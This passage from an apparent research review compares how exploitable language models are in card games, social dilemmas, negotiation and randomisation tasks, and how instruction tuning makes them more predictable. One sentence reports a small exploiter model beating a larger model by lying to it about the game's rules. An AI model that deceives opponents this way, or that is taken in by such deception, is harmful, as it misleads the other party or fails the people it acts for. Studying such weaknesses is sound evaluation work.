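Training an exploiter against every model takes a lot of compute, so studies that compare many models mostly use tournament scores or cooperation rates. These are only indirect signs of exploitability. A model can do well in a tournament because no opponent exploited its habits, and a model that cooperates often may still stop as soon as an opponent defects.

### What to hold fixed

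Shadarevian and colleagues ran a card-game tournament in which each pair of models played every deal twice, swapping seats the second time, so that neither model could gain an advantage from better cards or a better seat. The prompt, the order of the options and the scale of the payoffs should also be the same for every model. Even with these controls, a model's score depends on its opponents.

GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score in the tournament, but it finished 0.95 chips below average in one of the 50 games. That game has three cards (jack, queen and king), and both players know who holds the queen, so the other player must have the jack or the king. In equilibrium, the other player always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack 9 times in 13, which leaves the player with the queen indifferent between calling and folding. Astra derived this strategy and bluffed, but Llama 3.3 70B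 called every time, and Astra lost six chips per bluff.

GPT-5.4 folded its queens, which was right in this tournament because hardly anyone bluffed. The habit was still exploitable, since an opponent who noticed it could bluff with every jack and win whenever GPT-5.4 held a queen. Astra played like an equilibrium player and lost chips because its opponents bluffed so rarely.

Reasoning effort is hard to equalise because each developer defines its own settings. In the tournament, Astra and GPT-5.4 ran at "high" and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at "max", which may not allow similar amounts of reasoning. Shadarevian and colleagues also tested four models at low and high effort on identical deals. All four won more chips at high effort, by 0.06 to 0.53 a game, but the gain was statistically significant only for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A study that can't match effort across developers should at least test each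 model at more than one setting.

Less visible settings can also affect results. Shadarevian and colleagues gave models the same prompt ten times to see whether they mixed their moves, but the requests to three of Google's models used a fixed random seed, so those models repeated the same answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash looked far from the equilibrium mix in this test, although its tournament decisions were indistinguishable from that mix.

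Uncertainty comes from the choice of games as well as the number of deals. If a model's strength varies from game to game with a standard deviation of 1 chip, averaging over 50 games leaves a standard error of about 0.14 chips in its estimated strength on games of that kind, however many deals it plays. With four games, the standard error is 0.5 chips. The intervals on the tournament leaderboard omit this uncertainty because they are computed by resampling deals from the same 50 games. Shadarevian and colleagues partly address this by recalculating the ranking from random sets of 12 games, which typically gives a correlation of 0.94 with the full ranking. The significant result for Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning effort comes from only three games, so it is weak evidence about other games.

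Comparing developers also requires several models from each, preferably of different sizes and ages. With only one model per developer, researchers can't distinguish the developer's influence from the quirks of that model.

### Zero-sum card games

Matches against equilibrium opponents give the most direct comparison. The frontier models broke even in these matches, and the weakest models lost. To find where the losses come from, Shadarevian and colleagues scored about 66,000 tournament decisions by how many chips each gave up compared with the best available move, assuming equilibrium play for the rest of the deal.

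| Share of moves that give up nothing | Frontier models | Weakest models |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest third of the games | 98% | 89% |
| Hardest third of the games | 93% | 69% |

The bottom row is based on only two games, because the other hard games were too large to score. Astra, the exception among the frontier models, gave up nothing in 99 percent of its decisions and did almost as well in the hardest games as in the easiest.

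Most of the weak models' losses came from simple mistakes. Deals in which they held a weak hand accounted for 56 percent of their deficit against the top six models, and the mistake that lost them the most chips was calling a bet with such a hand. This mistake loses chips against almost any opponent, even one who knows nothing about the model. Better models make fewer of these mistakes, which helps explain why they are harder to beat.

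The frontier models are less impressive on predictability, which is a separate weakness. Astra changed its answer in only 9 percent of the situations where the equilibrium calls for mixing. If its other moves were at equilibrium, an opponent who exploited this would gain only about 0.02 chips a deal, a third of the average for the top models. The loss is probably this small in these games because the shuffle supplies much of the randomness that the model does not. If a player always bets with a jack or a king and always checks with a queen, an opponent who can't see the card can't tell which move is coming. Matching pennies has no hidden cards, so a predictable player loses the full amount.

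Knowing a model's developer helps little in predicting how it plays these games. On identical prompts, models of similar strength agreed more often than other pairs, but models from the same developer agreed no more often than models from different developers. Google's models ranged from 0.63 chips a game above average (Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 0.47 below (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the newer Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 0.45 above average.

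The ranking also holds in unfamiliar games of a similar type. Shadarevian and colleagues predicted each model's strength in ten new betting games before anyone played them, and the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.96. In ten card games without betting, the correlation with the original ranking was 0.83.

### Cooperation in repeated games

The developer seems to matter more in social dilemmas. Affonso had 25 models play ten such games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three games in which players contribute to a shared pot. Most of the ten games had a known length of ten rounds.

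| Developer | Models | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 39.3% (Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning) | 71.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| OpenAI | 8 | 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano) | 53.7% (GPT-4.1) |
| Google | 6 | 8.3% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 56.8% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 31.0% (V3) | 36.6% (R1) |

Anthropic's four larger models all fall between 69 and 72 percent, and its two small Haiku models are at 39 and 40 percent.

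Among the 20 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the developer accounts for about 36 percent of the variance in the published cooperation rates, compared with about 10 percent if developer labels were assigned at random. Most of the variation is between models from the same developer, so Affonso's claim that the developer is the dominant predictor of cooperation is too strong. Rates within a developer don't follow a simple trend over time. OpenAI's fell to 1.5 percent with GPT-5 Nano but was back at 48.4 percent with GPT-5.4. Google's rose to 56 percent with Gemini 3 Pro and then dropped to 36 percent with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

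The models also faced different opponents. The nine most advanced ones played only against scripted strategies such as tit-for-tat, while the other 16 also played each other. This affects the comparison because most of the models cooperate mainly with opponents who cooperate. After an opponent cooperated, Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time and Haiku 4.5 (without reasoning) 68.5 percent. Both rarely cooperated after a defection. But Opus's opponents had cooperated in 72 percent of the preceding rounds, and Haiku's in only 50 percent. With the same mix of opponents' moves, the two models' cooperation rates would differ by 12 to 17 percentage points instead of 32. This correction is rough because the opponents were partly reacting to the models.

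The more useful measure of exploitability is how often a model cooperates after its opponent defects. Combined with the first-round cooperation rate, it gives an estimate of how many rounds out of ten the model would cooperate against an opponent who always defects. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of those rounds puts the model another 5 points behind the opponent. Tit-for-tat would cooperate only in the first round.

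| Model | Cooperation rate | Cooperates after a defection | Estimated rounds conceded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 4.5% | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 8.8% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 2.8% | 1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 1.5% | 1.0 |
| Ministral 14B | 37.5% | 24.1% | 2.2 to 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.6% | 22.8% | 2.1 to 3.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 22.2% | 2.0 to 3.0 |
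| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.1 |

The ranges allow for any first-round rate because Affonso's paper gives round-by-round figures for only nine models. The estimates also assume that a model responds to a constant defector as it responded to defections in general across all ten games. Even so, the estimates suggest that a model's cooperation rate is a poor guide to its exploitability. Llama cooperates less than a third as often as Opus but concedes more to a defector. GPT-5 Nano concedes almost nothing, but only because it hardly ever cooperates.

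### What each model concedes at the end

A constant defector tests only one kind of weakness. An opponent could also cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, when the model can no longer retaliate. Affonso's 13 scripted strategies for the prisoner's dilemma don't include this one, but the round-by-round cooperation rates give an idea of what would happen.

Affonso distinguishes three patterns. Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still cooperate in 56 to 59 percent of final rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperates in 54 percent of ninth rounds and never in the tenth. GPT-5 Nano defects from the start. The table gives total payoffs over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma for a pure version of each pattern, assuming the first two otherwise play tit-for-tat.

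| Pattern | Against an opponent who defects only in round 10 | Against a best response |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates to the end | model 27, opponent 32 | model 27, opponent 32 |
| Defects only in the last round | 28 each | model 25, opponent 30 |
| Always defects | model 46, opponent 1 | 10 each |

The model that cooperates to the end falls 5 points behind a last-round defector. Defecting in the last round avoids this, but an opponent who expects it can defect one round earlier and finish 5 points ahead.

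Real models are less consistent than these patterns. Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57 percent of final rounds, but that figure includes matches against opponents who had always defected. On average, 72 percent of its opponents cooperated in earlier rounds. If the same share cooperated in the ninth round, Opus cooperated with about 77 percent of those opponents in the tenth. An opponent that defected only in the last round would then finish 3.8 points ahead of Opus on average.

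Affonso describes cooperation of this kind as robust to endgame exploitation. That is true for the partner, who can trust Opus in the last round more than Gemini, but this cooperation is a weakness for the person Opus is playing for, although a small one in a ten-round match. Some models not made by Google also defect in the last round. GPT-4.1's cooperation fell from 47 percent in the ninth round to 1.5 percent in the tenth, and even one of Anthropic's larger models, Sonnet 4.5, dropped to 32 percent.

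### Why the same models defect elsewhere

Other experiments had almost the opposite result. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play single-round versions of four social dilemmas. All the recent models defected nearly every time, and only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The recent models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had cooperated in the first round of all 87 of its matches in Affonso's study.

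The experiments differ in at least two ways. The models in *CoopEval* played once, rather than ten times as in Affonso's study, and were told to maximise their own points. The sample prompt in Affonso's study doesn't state a goal.

Playing each game only once explains much of the defection. When Tewolde and colleagues repeated the same games with the same instruction to be selfish, the models cooperated much more. Average payoffs rose from 0.07 to 0.59, on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates. After each round, the game continued with a probability of 0.8, and players could see what had happened in the last three rounds. The models mostly justified their choices by self-interest, so an instruction to be selfish doesn't rule out cooperation when the players may play again.

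The average payoff was also lower, at 0.32, in a version where players changed partners each round but could see how the new partner had behaved. It fell to 0.23 when players also had information about the partner's earlier partners. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. Cooperation rates measured with one fixed partner therefore may not apply to an agent that deals with a different trader each time.

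The way a prompt presents the game also has a large effect. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,535 one-shot dilemmas as stories about AI risks, with the outcomes described in words. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit them, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both defected in *CoopEval*, but when each played a copy of itself in the 490 stories built on the prisoner's dilemma, Sonnet 4.5 reached the cooperative outcome 75 percent of the time and GPT-5.2 did so 59 percent of the time.

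Cobben and colleagues then added the payoffs to the stories as numbers. In the prisoner's dilemma and chicken (a game in which both players do worst if neither gives way), the share of outcomes that were best for the two players together fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. The drop was 15 to 30 points for several models, including the GPT-5 family and Gemini 3 Flash, but Sonnet 4.5 hardly changed. When models were given only the payoffs, without the stories, they played the equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, which is to defect, about 91 percent of the time.

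Repetition and presentation both make a large difference. The effect of the stated goal is still unclear, because none of these experiments changes only the goal. Affonso planned to vary it but didn't do so at scale. One comparison suggests the goal may matter. The last of ten rounds is close to a one-shot game, since there is no future cooperation to protect, and Sonnet 4.5 still cooperated in that round 32 percent of the time without an instruction to maximise its points. But it also had nine rounds of history with the opponent, which could equally explain the difference.

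### Cooperative models in mixed pairings

Most of the story results come from models playing copies of themselves. This hides exploitability, because a cooperative model does well against its copy and never meets an opponent that would take advantage of it. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, the share of best joint outcomes fell by 6 percentage points on average, and the most cooperative models lost the most.

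Part of this difference comes from the models' baseline scores. Opus 4.5 cooperated with its copies in 98 percent of the prisoner's dilemma stories, so almost any other partner would lower its score, while Grok 4.1 Fast cooperated in only 2 percent, so its score could hardly fall. The score also measures how well both players do together, so it doesn't show which of them loses more when cooperation fails.

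Qwen3 30B reached the cooperative outcome in 13 percent of these stories. If this rate and Opus's are roughly the chance that each model cooperates, Opus would cooperate and Qwen would defect in about 85 percent of stories, giving Opus its worst outcome and Qwen its best. The models choose once and don't communicate, so they can't adjust to each other.

Tewolde and colleagues report each model's own payoffs against a mixed group, which is closer to a direct measure of exploitability. GPT-4o scored −0.13 in the one-shot games, while the other five models scored between 0.09 and 0.14. In all four games, the payoff when everyone defects is also the security level, so GPT-4o earned less than it could have guaranteed by defecting. A dedicated exploiter would have lowered GPT-4o's payoff at least as much, since these opponents were not playing to exploit it.

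Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned more. In the one-shot games, cooperative models such as GPT-4o disappeared and everyone's payoffs fell. In the repeated games, the surviving models cooperated almost all the time and averaged a payoff of 0.99. Replacing exploitable models with tougher ones can therefore raise or lower cooperation, depending on whether the game lets players respond to each other.

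### Negotiation

Negotiation is harder to compare because a model can either fail to reach a good deal or reach one and get too little of it. Shadarevian and colleagues tested for both problems by having ten models negotiate a four-issue contract. Each side knew only its own valuation, and the two could exchange non-binding messages.

The stronger card players generally earned more, with a correlation of 0.82 between the two rankings. Card strength had a correlation of only 0.54 with the total value of the deals, so the stronger models were better at claiming value than at creating it. Most of the difference came from Astra and GPT-5.4, which were clearly ahead, and Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3.5, which were clearly behind. The other six were close together, with DeepSeek V3.1 slightly ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their order could easily be chance given 36 pairs of matches among ten models.

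The five weaker models also sometimes accepted deals worth less to them than walking away, and they accounted for all but one of such deals. Because walking away was always possible, accepting these deals gave them less than their security level, which is a mistake that is exploitable by definition.

The contract experiments in *CoopEval* show that a capable model can also concede too much to other players. Each player proposed a contract with payments that depended on the players' actions, the group voted, and everyone played the dilemma under the winning contract. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it could have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56, below the much smaller Qwen3 30B at 0.78. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice. Its loss shrank in the simulation as GPT-4o and Qwen, which occasionally defected, became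 rarer. The uncertainty on both Claude's and Qwen's scores is nearly 0.3, so their order isn't reliable, but Gemini's lead over Claude is more credible.

An agent that promises to give way may also encourage other models to exploit it. Cobben and colleagues added messages or contracts to the stories based on the game of chicken, telling each model that the other side would give way. The models often responded by not giving way. Mutual disasters rose from 6 percent of cases to 26 percent with messages and 38 percent with contracts.

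### Does capability make a model harder to exploit?

The card games support this claim best. Stronger models lose fewer chips to an equilibrium opponent, and an opponent gains less from their failure to mix. But strategic skill isn't quite the same as general capability. Shadarevian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between their ranking and LMArena, which ranks chatbots by people's votes on their answers. Of the models they compared, Claude Fable 5.1 came first on LMArena but sixth in the card games, while Astra came fifth on LMArena and first in the card games.

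They also built six new games, including a board game, a market and the contract negotiation. The card-game ranking correlated at 0.95 with the models' combined results in these games, compared with 0.72 for LMArena. Results in other games are therefore a better guide than general benchmarks to how well a model will play an unfamiliar two-player game. However, the new games didn't test how well models resist a dedicated exploiter, which is a different skill from playing well.

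In matching pennies without a random-number tool, Foster's three frontier models were about as exploitable as two of the three open-weight models. Greater capability helps a model work out how often to play each move, but doesn't enable it to randomize its moves accordingly.

In social dilemmas, there is no consistent relationship between a model's capability and how it plays. In the stories based on the prisoner's dilemma, Llama 3.2 3B cooperated 77 percent of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 9 percent, but Opus 4.5 cooperated more than either. Cobben and colleagues also found no steady link between capability and how well the players did together. In Affonso's repeated games, the small GPT-5 Nano conceded less to a defector than any of the larger models in the table above, so low exploitability alone does not show that a model is a sophisticated player.

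Reasoning doesn't give a consistent advantage either. In Affonso's data, turning reasoning on made Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly less likely to cooperate after a defection. But DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, cooperated after a defection 22.8 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent for DeepSeek V3, which answers without extended reasoning. In the repeated games in *CoopEval*, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.63 with reasoning and 0.65 without.

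The games probably differ because of what each one demands. Calling with a weak hand, or accepting a deal worth less than no deal, is a mistake against almost any opponent, and capable models make fewer such mistakes. Whether to cooperate depends on what the other player will do, which a model often can't know. A capable model that cooperates by default will do well with players who reciprocate and lose to players who exploit this.

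Models can also lose through conversation, because an opponent can influence what they believe about the game. Piche and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter exploiter beat the much larger GPT-OSS-120B by lying about the rules. GPT-5.4 was one of the best negotiators in Shadarevian and colleagues' contract game, but it earned almost nothing against one hostile seller.

The evidence also covers models of different ages. Only the results for the card games and the six new games include models as recent as Astra and Fable 5.1. The newest models in the social-dilemma results are Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Cooperation has changed sharply between versions from the same developer, so anyone choosing among current models would have to measure them again in the game they care about.

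## Separating the effects of pre-training and instruction tuning

Comparing models from different developers can't show what causes their differences. Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B differ in pre-training data, size, tuning and chat format, and any of these could explain why Opus nearly stops cooperating after a defection while Llama keeps cooperating. To isolate the effect of tuning, a researcher has to compare a base model with its own tuned versions, which share the same pre-training. That rules out most commercial models, because their developers don't release the base models.

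The studies that compare pre-trained models with their instruction-tuned versions find that tuning makes models more predictable, which makes them easier to exploit in games like rock-paper-scissors. There is also some evidence, though much less, that tuning makes models less willing to cooperate with a defector in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Comparing a model with its own base

Even when a base model and a tuned model come from the same lineage, the prompt format can confound the comparison. The tuned model is trained on a chat template, which uses markers to separate the user's turn from the model's. The base model has had little or no training on those markers and just continues whatever text it receives. If each model gets the format that suits it, any difference in their answers could come from the tuning or from the format.

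One way to separate the two is to test both models in both formats. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, did this with 120 pairs of base and tuned models. Another is to keep the prompt the same and change only the weights. Jang and colleagues subtracted a base model's weights from those of its tuned successor and added a fraction α of the difference back to the base:

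weights(α) = base + α × (tuned − base)

Setting α = 0 gives the base model, and α = 1 gives the tuned one. Every version received the same prompt, which began with three worked examples so that the base model could do the task.

Any further training changes a model, so a careful study should also include a version trained further without instructions. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder is suitable because it starts from the same base as Qwen2.5-Instruct but continues pre-training on other text, much of it code.

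"Instruction tuning" also covers several training recipes, and a result from one may not hold for another. Testing several on the same base model helps, but the released checkpoints usually come from successive stages of one pipeline. The checkpoint after preference optimisation has also had supervised fine-tuning, so its score reflects the combined effect of both.

Running both models at the same temperature is the right way to measure how exploitable they are in normal use. But instruction tuning might only sharpen the base model's preferences, in which case a higher temperature could reverse the increase in exploitability. To test this, researchers can raise the tuned model's temperature until its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, matches the base model's.

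### An adversary that reads the model's probabilities

The most direct evidence about exploitability comes from *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025), which compares Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four tuned versions of each. Meta produced one of these, Llama-Instruct. The other three come from Tulu 3, an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. They are the checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning (Tulu-SFT), then direct preference optimisation (Tulu-DPO), and finally reinforcement learning (Tulu-Full).

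Each model played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors at a temperature of 1, with the earlier rounds in its prompt. Before every round, the adversary read the model's next-token probabilities, added up those for each move, and played the move that beats the most likely one. In hide-and-seek, the model picked a hiding place and the adversary searched the place the model was most likely to pick.

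The scores below are the percentage of rounds the model won minus the percentage it lost. The score for perfect mixing in hide-and-seek implies seven hiding places, since a player choosing among them at random would win six rounds in seven.

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect mixing | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
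| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu-SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu-DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu-Full | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base model did best in every column. To make the two games comparable, the losses below are measured from each game's value. In rock-paper-scissors, the 70B base model lost 15 of a possible 100 points and Llama-Instruct lost 50.1. In hide-and-seek, a player who always hides in the same place loses 171.4 points compared with perfect mixing. The base model lost 20.4 points (12 percent of that amount) and Llama-Instruct lost 109.4 (64 percent).

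The base models also randomised poorly, and instruction tuning made this weakness worse. The 8B base model lost almost 25 points per round, which is what a player who throws rock half the time would lose.

Most of the models scored better at the larger size. The larger version of every Tulu checkpoint scored better than or about the same as the smaller one, but Llama-Instruct got worse with size in both games.

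West and Potts measured predictability in rock-paper-scissors by determinism, their term for the probability of the model's most likely next move. It ranges from one third, when all three moves are equally likely, to 1, when the next move is certain. The base models were usually near one half and never came close to 1, while the 70B Llama-Instruct was almost completely predictable in some rounds. The adversary wins whenever the model makes its most likely move, so a model's losing rate should be close to its average determinism. The 70B base model lost 49.4 percent of rounds, and Llama-Instruct lost 67.1 percent.

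The tuned models were also more deterministic after a win or a tie than after a loss. The base models showed no such consistent pattern. An opponent without access to a tuned model's probabilities could exploit this difference by relying more on its predictions of the model's moves after the model wins or ties.

### Why supervised tuning appeared to do the least harm

Tulu-SFT had the second-best score in three of the four columns. In the fourth, hide-and-seek at 8B, Llama-Instruct beat it by about 5 points. These rankings alone are not enough to conclude that supervised fine-tuning is nearly harmless and that preference optimisation causes the harm.

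Tulu-SFT may do better than the other Tulu checkpoints simply because it has had one stage of tuning and they have had two or three. If every stage does some harm, the first checkpoint will do best regardless of which stage is most harmful. The drop at each stage is therefore more informative than the checkpoints' ranking.

| Stage | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
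|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base to Tulu-SFT | −3.8 | −6.3 | −52.0 | −44.8 |
| Tulu-SFT to Tulu-DPO | −9.5 | −12.7 | −31.8 | −36.4 |
| Tulu-DPO to Tulu-Full | −5.2 | +0.4 | −5.2 | −3.4 |

Preference optimisation hurt performance more than supervised fine-tuning did in rock-paper-scissors, but the reverse was true in hide-and-seek. The smallest differences may be noise. With 5,000 rounds per model, two rock-paper-scissors scores would have to differ by about 3.3 points to be distinguishable if rounds were independent. Rounds in the same game aren't independent, so the true threshold is higher.

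The first row also reflects a change in prompt format. The base model received plain text, sometimes with different wording, while the tuned models received their chat templates. West and Potts did not test the tuned models on the base model's prompt, so some of the drop from base to Tulu-SFT could come from the format. The later rows don't have this problem because all the Tulu checkpoints use the same template.

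They did try to match entropy, but only on a simpler task, choosing a random whole number from 0 to 10. At the normal temperature, the tuned models chose 7 far too often. For each tuned 8B model, they raised the temperature until its entropy was at least as high as the base model's. The tuned models' numbers were still less uniform than the base model's, because much of the added randomness went into outputs that weren't valid numbers. The same may well happen with moves in a game, but nobody has checked.

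### What the adversary's access changes

A competitor facing an agent in a marketplace sees only its moves, so the scores overstate what such an opponent would win.

They also understate what a perfect opponent with the same access could win. Suppose a model will play rock with probability 0.40, scissors with 0.35 and paper with 0.25. The adversary plays paper, because paper beats the most likely move, and expects to gain 0.05 points. Rock would have an expected gain of 0.10, because it beats scissors and loses only to the least likely move. The adversary also never sacrifices a round to make the model more predictable later.

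The ranking of base and tuned models would probably be the same against a less informed opponent. A strong habit takes fewer observations to learn than a weak one, so limited access should protect the base model at least as much as the tuned ones. This is a guess that a trained exploiter of the kind described earlier could test. The bigger limitation is that every model in the study comes from Llama 3.1.

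### How tuning removes randomness

Jang and colleagues cover more model families with a simpler task. They asked each model to pick one option at random with stated probabilities, repeated the request 200 times, and measured the total variation distance between the distribution of answers and the target, where 0 is a perfect match. The table shows the average distance across five targets, including a fair coin and an equal choice among five numbers.

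| Family | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

In matching pennies with one point at stake, an opponent who knows how often a player chooses heads and tails earns, on average, twice the distance between those frequencies and an equal split. On the fair coin, Llama's distance was 0.05 before tuning and 0.41 after, so an opponent's gain would rise from 0.10 to 0.82 points a round if the model played the game with the same frequencies. But on a 70/30 choice, tuning brought Llama closer to the target, reducing its distance from 0.15 to 0.02.

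Extra training alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. Qwen2.5-Coder was trained on trillions of additional tokens of non-instruction text and scored 0.168, slightly better than its base model. The experiment that changes only the weights suggests that instruction tuning is the cause.

| Share of the tuning update applied | OLMo-2, base to supervised fine-tuning | Qwen2.5, base to Instruct |
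|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.236 | 0.198 |
| 50% | 0.254 | 0.291 |
| 100% | 0.317 | 0.459 |
| 125% | 0.410 | 0.519 |

Every row used the same prompt, so format can't explain the increase. With its usual chat template, Qwen2.5-Instruct had an error of 0.540, 0.337 more than its base model. With the shared prompt, the increase was 0.261, so about three quarters of the gap remained. For OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the template made almost no difference.

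There is a good theoretical reason to expect preference training to have this effect. Many methods reward the model for answers that people prefer and penalise it for moving too far from its starting probabilities. As Shapira and colleagues explain, drawing on earlier theory, the best solution to that trade-off is

P_tuned(answer) ∝ P_start(answer) × exp(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model starts by playing rock 40 percent of the time and paper and scissors 30 percent each. If training gives rock a reward just 1 point higher than the others, and β is 0.5, rock's weight grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The model now plays rock 83 percent of the time. A best response used to earn 0.10 points a round and now earns 0.75. A small and quite arbitrary preference for one answer becomes a strong habit, because the training scores each answer separately and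 nothing in it rewards variety across answers.

However, preference training can't be the whole explanation. Mistral's developer describes its tuning as supervised, with no reinforcement learning from human feedback, and its error still rose by 0.25. In OLMo-2, whose developer released every stage, the error rose from 0.236 to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after preference optimisation and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The first two stages raised the error by about the same amount. Supervised fine-tuning probably raises it because the model is usually shown one good answer to each prompt, which trains it to respond as if each prompt had only one.

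Which stage reduces output diversity most may depend on the training data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracked several model lineages from the same Olmo 3 base and measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt varied in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

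| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | single stage | 93% |

The Think lineage was trained on reasoning written by only two other models, and nearly all of its loss of diversity came at the supervised stage. The Instruct lineage was trained on a wider range of sources and lost more diversity in later stages. Its figures are a little hard to interpret because its supervised training started from the Think checkpoint and recovered some of the diversity already lost. RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model and kept most of their diversity, so reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow a model's answers.

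These tasks include summaries, code and stories but no games, and a model can write varied stories and still always play rock in rock-paper-scissors. The results are therefore useful mainly as a warning against assuming that supervised fine-tuning preserves diversity. Karouzos and colleagues also found that switching off the Think models' reasoning didn't restore diversity, which suggests that the loss is in the weights rather than a result of reasoning before answering.

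### What survives the loss

As in the experiments described earlier, tuned models can still express the right mixture even when their individual choices don't follow it. When Jang and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose A with a probability of 70 percent and B with 30 percent, it chose A in all 200 replies. When asked for a list of 20 draws in one reply, it came within 0.05 of the target. The Llama base model could also write such lists fairly accurately, so the ability was present before tuning.

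The raw scores behind GPT-4o's choice show why raising the temperature won't help. Without any stated probabilities, its score for the likelier letter was 6.5 higher than for the other. Stating the 70/30 split increased the gap to 14.75, so the instruction to mix made the model more certain. The temperature that would restore the right mixture is

T = 14.75 / ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 17

The highest setting that OpenAI allows is 2, at which the model would still choose A more than 99.9 percent of the time.

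As noted earlier, though, such lists tend to be too even. West and Potts asked for ten random numbers from 0 to 10 in one reply, and for every tuned model the most common result was a list without repeats. A random list has no repeats only about once in 650 tries, and contains 3.2 repeats on average. The base models came much closer to these figures.

West and Potts, and Jang and colleagues, compared instruction-tuned models with their base models. The tuned models have 7 to 70 billion parameters and answered immediately. Newer models with a random-number tool can avoid much of the problem, as Foster's results with Claude Haiku 5.5 show.

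### A tendency to cooperate inside Llama 3 8B

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee its security level by always defecting, so it doesn't need to be unpredictable to be safe. A model is exploitable here if it keeps cooperating with a defector, so the question is whether tuning makes this more or less likely.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, looked for the source of that willingness inside Llama 3 8B. The model has 32 layers, which run in sequence, and each adds to the values in a list of numbers called the residual stream. Only the values after the last layer determine the next word. A technique called the logit lens converts the values after an earlier layer into word probabilities, as if the network ended there.

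They gave the tuned model prompts in which both players had defected for 5 to 24 rounds, and compared the probabilities of "Cooperate" and "Defect" after each layer. "Defect" was more likely through about the first three quarters of the layers. The share of "Cooperate" then rose sharply to 95 percent at the second-to-last layer and fell to 39 percent at the last.

The base model had a stronger tendency to cooperate than the tuned model. Its readout for cooperation passed 60 percent by layer 13, reached about 99 percent near layer 27 and stayed there. So the tendency must come from pre-training, and tuning seems to have added a partial correction at the end of the network. If the final readouts were the models' actual chances of cooperating, then against a constant defector the base model would earn almost nothing and the tuned model would earn 0.61 points a round, while either could guarantee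 1 point by defecting.

This comparison warrants caution because the base model's curve comes from an earlier version of the experiment, in which the program that generated the prompts did not use a fixed random seed. The tuned model peaked at about 80 percent in that version and at 95 percent in the repeat with fixed prompts. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did not repeat the base model's test. They think the contrast between the two models is large enough to hold anyway, which is plausible, but a shift of about 15 points from the choice of prompts alone is a reason for doubt.

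The readout also differs from actual play. The prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning before an answer, so neither "Cooperate" nor "Defect" was the model's most likely next word. In the printed samples, the tuned model continued with "Please respond with your answer." The 39 percent is one unlikely word's share of the combined probability of two. In real games with its usual chat template and a request for a one-word answer, the same model cooperated in 2 percent of rounds.

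Llama 3 70B, one of the larger models, had a final readout of 82 percent for cooperation but defected in nearly every round when it reasoned step by step. These results contradict the paper's own claim that the readouts rank the models in the same order as their play with step-by-step reasoning.

### Testing the cause

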